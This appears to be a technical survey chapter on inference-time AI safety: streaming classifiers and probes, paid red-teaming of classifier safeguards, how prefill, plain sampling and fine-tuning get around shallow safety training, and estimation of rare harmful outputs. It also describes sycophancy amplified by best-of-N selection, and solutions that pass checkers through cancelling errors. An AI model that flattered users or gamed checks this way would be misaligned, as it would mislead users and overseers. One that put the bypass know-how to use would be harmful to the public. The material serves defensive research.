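Deployed systems often use the simplest design, a classifier that checks the text and stops generation if it detects harmful content. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a constitution, a written description of what is and isn't allowed. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as it streamed to the user. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

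In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers that check the prompt and the answer separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. They replaced these classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation.

To save computation, they then added a probe, a simple classifier that reuses the internal activations the model already computes while writing. At each token, the probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. For a model such as Gemma 3 27B, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

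The probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a harm probability of 50 per cent throughout that paragraph. That would be correct for a value model, which should predict what comes next, but a halting classifier should keep its score low until harm appears, because a single false alarm ends the answer.

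Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger the alarm. They also weight the loss at each token by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar z_u}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If the scores at three points in a harmful answer are −4, −3 and 3, the last point gets 99.7 per cent of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided it recognises the harmful part. In a harmless answer, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the most confident false alarm.

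In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the larger classifier. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes.

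### Protection, refusals and cost

Anthropic paid people to look for ways around four versions of the system. Each person was asked to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows computation relative to the first row.

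| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

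The clearest gain is that the final system uses about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier does. If the system in the first row used about as much computation as the original one, the final system would add less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Even so, it stops only about one conversation in 2,000, and some of those may be harmful.

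The evidence on protection is encouraging but limited. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. The paid testers had not found one for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

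Another limit of streaming is that the user has already seen whatever came before the halt. When the researchers compared classifiers on recorded attacks, they counted a flag at any point in the answer as a successful defence, which they note may underestimate how often attacks succeed. The delay matters little for long technical instructions, which are useless if cut short, but more for a password or a name, which could appear in full before the average over recent tokens rises.

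Steering a decoder by a safety score can lead it to over-optimise the score. Halting avoids this problem because a classifier that only stops text doesn't make the decoder more likely to choose any particular harmful answer. Attackers can still search for the classifier's mistakes by trying many prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using classifier signals in sampling in future. That might replace some refusals with useful answers, but the decoder could then over-optimise those signals too.

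### Sending a request to a weaker model

A system that detects a risky request can send it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards did this with some requests, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The user still gets an answer, but without the stronger model's full abilities.

Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive. A biology student whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a less capable answer instead of none, so the operator can set a lower threshold. Protection then depends on the weaker model either refusing harmful requests or being unable to help much with them. Rerouting suits dangers that grow with a model's ability, such as finding new software flaws, but does little against harms that a weaker model can cause just as well, such as abusive messages.

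### What the guarantees cover

The word "guarantee" has a different meaning for each of these methods.

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated price of harm | Average cost over many answers | Exact tilting, and prompts like those used to set the price |
| InferenceGuard | Total cost of each answer | An optimal decoder, and an answer within the budget for it to find |
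| Value filter, formula | Share of safe answers disturbed | Exact values |
| Value filter, calibrated threshold | Share of safe answers disturbed | New safe answers from the same source as the calibration set |
| Constitutional classifiers | Nothing by proof; tests measure successful attacks | Future attackers no better than the testers |

All of them concern harm as the scorer defines it, on the kind of input that the operator used to train or calibrate the scorer. Suppose 10 per cent of a base model's answers are harmful and the scorer recognises 95 per cent of those. If a decoder blocked every answer the scorer flagged, about one answer in 200 would still be harmful, though the scorer would rate them all safe. The scope can also be narrow. Anthropic's tests covered questions about weapons of mass destruction, so they give no information about fraud or self-harm.

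The second condition fails most easily under attack. A threshold that disturbs 5 per cent of safe answers in English chat may disturb far more in another language, or the scorer may miss more harm there. Operators can recalibrate for a new language once they have data, but not for an attacker, who looks for inputs unlike any in the calibration set.

An operator can test the first condition with human reviewers or a judge that wasn't used to build the scorer. Few of the experiments above included such a test, and when Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as an outside judge, the benefit of the safety penalty almost disappeared. These guarantees are most useful for showing that a decoder follows its scorer, but they don't show that the scorer is right. They also hold only while the operator keeps the decoder or classifier switched on.

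## Alignment in the decoder or in the weights

A guided decoder leaves the model unchanged, so its protection disappears when someone runs the same weights with plain sampling. Safety training changes the model's probabilities, so its effects are present in every copy of the weights, although those effects can be weaker than they look.

### The same weights under another decoder

A developer who publishes a model's weights can release a recommended scorer with them, but the scorer restrains only the users who choose to run it.

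A thief who copies a model's weights has the same freedom. Stolen weights may be even more dangerous than those of an equally capable open model, because a company that expects to run a model only with its own decoder has less reason to train dangerous abilities out of it.

Providers can also run their own models without the public safeguards. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes hacking tests in which evaluators compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with closed US models. They tested the closed models without the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. Staff who use a model this way for research or coding depend on its training, the permissions they give it and any separate monitoring.

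With a hosted model, by contrast, the provider runs the decoder and can decide which settings customers may change.

| Situation | Who chooses the decoder | Protection that remains | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Each user | Safety training, and gaps in what the model knows | Publish a safer version, but not withdraw the old one |
| Stolen weights | The thief | Safety training, and gaps in what the model knows | Very little |
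| Internal use without safeguards | The provider's staff | Safety training, permissions and monitoring | Switch the safeguards back on |
| Hosted model with adjustable settings | The provider, within which customers adjust some values | Safety training and the provider's classifiers | Restrict the settings or update the classifiers |

### Restrictions on sampling settings

Changing the decoding settings alone has weakened the safety training of some open models. Several providers now stop customers from changing these settings on hosted models. The next table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic's *Migration guide*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Moonshot AI's *Models overview* and an account on Vincent Schmalbach's website of Google's migration guide. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens.

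| Provider | Models | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Sonnet 5 | Non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No control of temperature or top-p, and no access to token probabilities |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The same, unless the customer turns reasoning off |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k |
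| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Fixed temperature and top-p |

Not all of these should count as safety measures. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for the restriction, and neither do Anthropic's release notes announcing it for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The companies may have found that their reasoning models work best at the settings used in training.

The restrictions also apply only on the provider's own servers. Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K3 and does not let customers change the temperature. But NVIDIA hosts a copy of the same model and lets users set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1, according to its documentation, *Request response from the model*. People who download the weights can use any value.

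Sampling settings can affect other safeguards too. Anthropic watermarks text from some Claude models to identify it as AI-generated. According to Anthropic, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

Some of the restrictions make it harder for outsiders to build guided decoders. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with the five next-token probabilities that OpenAI's interface then returned, which is impossible when a provider returns none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rejects prefill, a feature that let customers write the opening of the model's answer. Blockwise selection and tree search need something like prefill because they continue from fragments the decoder has already chosen. Customers can still sample several complete answers and pick the safest or the most harmful one.

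### Safety training in the first few tokens

Prefill matters for safety because safety training can change the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. Qi and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Suppose an untrained model begins a refusal 5 per cent of the time when given a certain harmful request, and training raises this to 99 per cent by changing only the first token's probabilities. The trained model then diverges from the original by about 2.9 nats, all at the first token. It looks safe in ordinary tests, but if an answer doesn't start with a refusal, the rest is as harmful as it would have been without training.

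Qi and colleagues showed why training can produce this shortcut. When they made refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training, it became about as safe as a trained one, because it could already continue a refusal sensibly once given the right opening. They also found that current safety training mostly changes the model's output at these first positions. They argue that this is why anything that produces a different opening can bypass the training, and why later fine-tuning can undo it.

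One response is to protect the opening tokens more carefully. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes several such methods. Constrained fine-tuning keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens fixed while a developer trains the model on something else. SafeDecoding protects the first two tokens during generation, and MOGU protects the first five. According to the paper, these methods often need hand-tuned settings and behave inconsistently on borderline prompts.

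*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for a safety signal later in the answer. It inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a partly written answer and reads the model's internal state at those tokens. Harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from this state as the answer gets longer, and the signal is much clearer than at the last token the model wrote. A model can therefore hold information that its answer is harmful while it continues to write it. The decoder still has to insert the tokens and act on the result, so a user with the weights can skip this step.

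*ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early in the response, but it replaces the refusal opening with an assessment of the request and then a decision, which determines what kind of answer follows. The paper compares its trained model with an unaligned one token by token. The difference is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. An attacker can therefore no longer get past the training by changing one opening phrase. However, because the difference fades, the text after the decision still depends heavily on a small number of positions.

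### The case for the decoder

A provider can correct a decoder quickly. If users find a kind of harmful request that a safety classifier misses, the provider can lower a threshold the same day, or retrain a small classifier without changing the main model. Changing the main model takes another training run, and the new weights may behave differently on unrelated tasks.

Operators can also adjust a decoder for different users and levels of risk without retraining the model. For example, when Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a request, Anthropic lets customers have another model answer it automatically, and recommends a fallback model based on the type of refusal. Anthropic can revise this policy without changing the weights.

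Evaluators have a legitimate reason to switch a decoder off. They can run the same model with and without it and attribute the difference in behaviour to the decoder. The tests that TechInformed describes relied on the outer safeguards being separate from the closed models to measure what the models could do without them. Comparing models before and after safety training is less informative, because training may change abilities and refusals at the same time.

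The remaining argument is that training can have side effects, because it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons may also refuse a pharmacist's legitimate questions. The value filter described earlier can leave most of the base model's answers unchanged, and its mistakes stop when the operator removes it.

A decoder may be easier to repair than a trained model but still give worse answers in ordinary use. Chittepu and colleagues found that fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety beat every decoding method they tried. Guided decoding also has side effects, such as extra delay, needless changes to safe answers and over-optimisation of the scorer.

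### The case against relying on it

The main objection to putting alignment in the decoder is that anyone who controls the weights can remove it. Standard software uses plain sampling by default, so they don't need to train anything or find a clever prompt. The decoder kept the harmful behaviour out of the output without removing it from the model.

Guided decoding also works for any objective, so the same algorithm can steer a model towards harmless or harmful answers, depending on the scorer. The scorer can be much smaller than the model it steers. In the GenARM experiments, a 7-billion-parameter scorer steered a 70-billion-parameter model. Research that reduces the compute needed for steering therefore helps careless and malicious operators as well as careful ones. Safety training doesn't prevent harmful steering, but it can make harmful continuations less probable, so finding them takes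 more search.

Safety built into the weights isn't permanent either, since fine-tuning can remove refusals. The safeguards differ in how much work it takes to get the harmful behaviour back. Removing a decoder takes no work, removing refusals takes some training, and teaching the model knowledge it never learned takes suitable data, expertise and more training. Developers who intend to publish weights therefore have a reason to think about what the model learns as well as what it refuses.

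### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI took the last of these approaches with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so Moonshot had to act before release to limit what every copy could do.

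Moonshot tested the effect on tasks that require a model to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Changing the decoder or scorer cannot simply remove this difference, because it comes from what the model learned. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3. Without the cuts, it would have scored about 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than 10 points.

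There are probably two reasons for this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so removing data from the later training could not erase what K3 had already learned. The company also trained it across hundreds of domains and reports large gains in coding. A model that is good at working with software can work out many attacks without examples, and it would be hard to remove that ability without making the model worse at programming.

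The practical benefit also depends on which other models are available. On Moonshot's own figures, an attacker could get a higher score by downloading DeepSeek's model. The cuts may also hinder defenders, who use many of the same skills to test their own systems. Even so, a modest reduction that stays in the weights protects against more people than a strong filter that users can delete. TechInformed reports that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during testing.

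### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Developers can also use search to change the weights. In distillation, they generate answers with a guided decoder, then train the model until plain sampling gives similar results. Users then get much of the benefit of guided decoding from a single sample.

*BOND* (2024) starts from the exact distribution that best-of-N produces and trains the model to match it. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, do the same by minimising the KL divergence of the trained model from best-of-N. Their objective has a simple form when the base model rarely repeats an answer. As shown earlier, best-of-N then multiplies an answer's base probability by $N\,F(y)^{N-1}$, where *F(y)* is the share of base answers that score no higher. Substituting this into the KL divergence shows that the best trained model *q* maximises

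$$(N-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log F(y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

This is the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the logarithm of an answer's percentile rank replaces the reward model's score. The logarithm strongly penalises poor answers but barely separates good ones. At N = 16, the odds of an answer at the 99th percentile against one at the 95th rise by a factor of only 1.9. This factor depends only on rank, so an extremely high score gives the top answer no more advantage than a narrow lead would.

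In experiments on controlled generation and summarisation, Amini and colleagues found that best-of-N was the most effective method. Their trained model, which generated one answer per query instead of N, came closest to it and did better than models trained with the standard objective. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a theoretical reason why best-of-N is a good target. Gui and colleagues, who developed a related distillation method called BoNBoN, showed that best-of-N with a suitable N approximately maximises a win-rate objective with a small KL penalty.

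Developers can repeat the process, starting each round from the model trained in the previous one. *Faster WIND* notes that BOND does this gradually, by updating its reference model with a moving average. Repetition compounds the selection, because the best of four answers, each already the best of four, is the best of 16. After five perfect rounds of best-of-4, the model would behave like best-of-1,024, at a divergence of about 5.9 nats, although no round compared more than four answers.

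### What distillation keeps and loses

Training a model to imitate the scorer's choices puts the scorer's errors into the weights along with its good judgements. In the earlier example, a reward model gave its highest scores to a serious flaw that appeared in one base answer in 1,000. Best-of-16 raised the flaw's frequency to 1.6 per cent, and a model that imitated best-of-16 perfectly would show it equally often. After five rounds of training, each perfectly imitating best-of-4 from the previous round's model, the figure would be about 64 per cent. Replacing the scorer would not help then, because the trained model no longer uses it. The developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy.

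Distillation also removes the limit that made best-of-N predictable, which is that no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. A trained network learns general tendencies from its examples. If the winning answers tended to sound confident, the network may produce confident answers even on subjects where the base model's answers were rightly hesitant.

Distillation also removes the chance to check each answer. Suppose a model writes a correct program one time in ten, and correct programs can be identified with a set of tests. Best-of-16 with those tests succeeds 81 per cent of the time. To match that, a distilled model would have to write a correct program on its first attempt 81 per cent of the time. Training on successful programs can teach it a better approach, but it may still need several attempts and the tests on an unfamiliar problem. The operator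 also can't draw more samples for a difficult question without adding a decoder again.

### Training on the results of tree search

*DeepSearch* puts Monte Carlo tree search inside the training of a small mathematical reasoning model. Search takes a lot of computation, so the method first tries each problem four times with ordinary sampling, and with its usual settings it searches only the problems on which all four attempts failed. Each search works as follows:

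1. The model proposes several next steps and continues until the branches reach final answers or the maximum depth.
2. A program checks the answers. If one is correct, the search rewards the steps that led to it. If none is, it penalises the wrong solution in which the model was most confident.
3. The search assigns more of the reward or penalty to later steps than to earlier ones.
4. It compares all the unexpanded steps in the tree, not just those below one branch, and continues from the most promising.

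Training then makes high-value steps more probable and low-value steps less probable. It also saves correct solutions so the system doesn't have to search for them again. DeepSeek had given up on tree search in training partly because it could not train an accurate value model. *DeepSearch* avoids that problem by working back from checked final answers.

After training, the model answers with ordinary sampling, without tree search. The table gives its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. The computation figures cover only the additional training.

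| Model | Average accuracy | Additional GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70% | – |
| More ordinary training | 61.78% | 326 |
| Much more ordinary training | 62.02% | 1,883 |
| Training with tree search | 62.95% | 330 |

With equal computation, search added 1.2 points more than ordinary training. The gain was small, but ordinary training had almost stopped improving the model. The results depended heavily on the details of the method. The first simple version lowered accuracy to 60.27 per cent, and penalising a random mistake gave 62.09 per cent, which was worse than penalising the most confident one.

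Here too, training builds the errors that the checker misses into the weights. The checker tests only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two cancelling errors gets the full reward, and training makes both errors more likely. For code, the equivalent would be a program that passes its tests without doing what the user asked. Search is good at finding such solutions, and training on them would make them part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

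### Training for later selection

A developer who plans to use best-of-N can train the model with that in mind. If a program recognises correct answers and the model solves a problem with probability *s* in one attempt, best-of-N succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^N$$

If a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, a gain of five percentage points is worth the same on either when it gives a single answer. With 16 attempts, the model is already almost certain to solve the first problem, but raising its success rate per attempt on the second from 2 to 7 per cent lifts its overall success rate there from 28 to 69 per cent. Training for selection therefore favours difficult problems and varied attempts over reliability on easy ones.

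*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared training a model directly for best-of-N with several forms of imitation, including training on the best of 16 samples, on all 16, and on samples weighted by a verifier's scores. The experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on competition mathematics. Imitation improved the model's best-of-N accuracy, but training directly for best-of-N improved it more.

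This kind of training can favor a model that is unsafe when run without selection. Suppose one model's answers always have a quality of 0.7, while another's are excellent half the time and harmful the other half. With a perfect scorer, best-of-16 returns a harmful answer from the second model only once in 65,536 queries on average, and its average quality is close to 1. Training for selection would therefore favor the second model, but anyone who then ran its weights with plain sampling would get harmful answers half the time.

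The Gemma experiments measured mathematical accuracy, so they don't show how strong this effect would be for harmful behaviour. A developer can guard against it by including the quality of single samples in the training objective. The developer then loses some of the benefit of selection but gets a model that behaves acceptably without it.

### A safety-trained model with a guided decoder

Most providers would do best to train the model for safety and add a guided decoder or classifier. If training leaves 1 per cent of answers to harmful requests unsafe and a filter catches 95 per cent of those, one answer in 2,000 is unsafe. Without the filter, the rate is 1 per cent, still far lower than for a model without safety training. Experiments mostly support this combination. Mudgal and colleagues needed much less selection to reach a given win rate when they started from a DPO-trained model, and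 InferenceGuard met its safety budget more often on a model with safety training.

The estimate of one in 2,000 assumes that the filter catches harmful answers that training missed as reliably as it catches others. This is unlikely if developers use the same preference data for training and for the filter, because any type of harm the annotators overlooked will be missing from both. The filter is more useful as a second layer when it is built from separate data and uses a different kind of scorer.

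A decoder meant to improve ordinary answers can also undo much of the model's safety training. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, and the decoder uses best-of-16 with a scorer trained only for helpfulness. If the scorer ranks any detailed answer above a refusal, the system complies about 15 per cent of the time, because one harmful draft among the 16 is enough. Shallow safety training is especially vulnerable, since token-level steering can defeat it by changing only the first few tokens. To prevent this, the operator can include harm in the score or remove unsafe drafts before comparing the rest, and should test the model both with and without the decoder it will use.

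How much a developer can rely on the decoder for safety depends on whether it releases the weights. A determined user of an open model can remove any safeguards in the decoder, leaving only what was trained into the weights, so the developer should judge the model's safety without those safeguards. A provider that keeps its weights private can leave more to the decoder, particularly rules that change often or differ between customers. It should still train the model to avoid harms that would be unacceptable if someone stole the weights or its own staff ran the model without the safeguards.

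## Testing and monitoring a model that searches

Safety tests often draw only one answer, or a few, for each prompt. This measures the base model under plain sampling, so it can be a poor guide to a system that draws many answers and selects one. As earlier examples showed, best-of-N can make a rare kind of harmful answer much more common or almost eliminate it, depending on how the scorer ranks such answers, but a one-sample test gives the same result in both cases.

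### What one sample per prompt misses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and a trained judge decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
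|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report harm on 63 per cent of requests even if the model never produced any. Olmo's result of 17.9 per cent suggests that the judge errs less often than that, because an error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a higher figure. The judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers.

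The last column describes someone who samples repeatedly in search of a harmful answer, not a product that selects by helpfulness or safety.

### Predicting the effect of selection

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the effect of best-of-N on any behaviour. Let *g(y)* be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let *u(y)* be the answer's percentile rank under the scorer. If no two answers have the same score, then

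$$\text{rate under best-of-}N - \text{base rate} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g(y),\, u(y)^{N-1}\right)$$

This follows from the factor $N u^{N-1}$ by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose 10 per cent of base answers agree with a user's mistake, and these are spread evenly over the top half of the scorer's ranking. Best-of-4 raises their share to about 19 per cent and best-of-16 to 20 per cent. The share levels off there because one in five answers agrees with the user throughout the top half.

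A tester can estimate the effect of best-of-N for many values of N from one pool of answers to a prompt. If the pool has M answers, the one ranked *k*-th from the bottom is selected from a fraction $\binom{k-1}{N-1} / \binom{M}{N}$ of all groups of N. With eight answers and N = 4, the top answer is selected half the time and the second 29 per cent of the time. If only the second is harmful, the estimated rate of harm is 12.5 per cent for plain sampling and 29 per cent for best-of-4. One prompt gives a very rough estimate, so the tester has to average over many prompts.

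### Sycophancy under best-of-N

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an early experiment on how selection affects sycophancy. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected among them with the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

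As N rose to 32, the selected answers became less likely to accept a wrong answer the user suggested or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But they were consistently more sycophantic than those the same reward model chose when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. By contrast, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. The two experiments started from different models and used different prompts, so they don't show what caused the difference, but testing one kind of optimisation clearly can't replace testing the other.

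In a harder test, the researchers instructed the Claude 1.3 model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. A scorer that always preferred truthful answers would still have chosen a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. The remaining 50 or so percentage points come from the reward model's errors.

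Shapira and colleagues later found a pattern that may explain the mixed results. They took many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-N then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A test that reports only the average over all prompts could show an improvement while the system gets worse on about a third of them.

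The average score is a reliable guide only to mild selection, because a few overrated answers can reverse the direction at large N.

How much a reward model favours agreement also depends on its training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more validating of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. The study did not test best-of-N selection,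 but a reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes would probably make its results more sycophantic on such claims.

In most results, guided decoding reduces harmful output when the scorer penalises harm. For example, *STAIR* (2025) reports that extra computation at inference, guided by a process reward model, consistently improved safety and helpfulness.

### Estimating rare outputs

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test with 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs from a different distribution, where the rare event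 is common, and then corrects for the change.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful answers. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more willing to comply, sample *k* answers from this altered model *q*, and compute

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

where *p* is the original model and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered model gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0002. In 500 samples it appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000, as it should be.

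The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. It requires access to the weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into its estimates. It can also miss harm without warning. If the original model has two equally likely kinds of harmful answer and the altered model practically never writes one of them, the estimate will usually be half the true value. The results were checked against 10,000 plain samples, which is too few to confirm the smallest estimates.

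The estimated risk of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a request was worded. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. With the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, it was 28 per cent. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the same question is worded differently.

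These estimates describe the base model. In principle, a tester can adapt them to best-of-N by multiplying each term by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of plain samples from the base model that score below the answer. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 and a score at the 99th percentile would have a probability of about 0.14 per cent under best-of-16.

A test might use 1,000 prompts, while a deployed model receives millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by extrapolating from the test prompts. It estimates each one's probability of producing the behaviour, takes the ten highest, and fits a straight line between log *n* and −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. The line implies that −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. If one prompt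 in 100 exceeds a probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 exceeds one in 10,000, then −log *p* has shrunk by a third. The forecast probability is then 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method's forecast was too low 72 per cent of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword as a stand-in for harm in general. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, an assumption that fails when attackers change their approach.

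*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing models available only through an interface. The method searches for prompts that produce increasingly severe behaviour and multiplies the shares that pass each successive threshold. If one in ten prompts passes at each of three stages, the estimated probability is one in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but it generates prompts from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that its results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. They tested it only on excessively long and repetitive answers, with greedy decoding.

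| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of harm on one prompt | Model weights and a judge | The altered model may miss some kinds of harm |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest chance of harm among many future prompts | Chance of harm on each prompt in a smaller test | Future prompts may differ, and the fit uses only ten values |
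| Eshra and colleagues | Chance that a random prompt causes severe behaviour | Answers from the model and a severity score | The prompts are artificial |

Testers also need realistic examples of rare behaviour, to see what it looks like and when it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing them. None of the existing training methods it tested beat a simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by repeated sampling and then fine-tuning the model on them. However, this baseline needs the most sampling for the rarest behaviour, which is where testers most need help.

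### Evaluating best-of-N from logged answers

An operator that already runs a model with plain sampling may have a log of prompts, answers and reliable outcomes, such as customer ratings or checked results. Schweisthal and colleagues use such a log to estimate how well best-of-N would do before deployment. Their method requires one logged outcome per prompt and fresh samples from the model, but no token probabilities.

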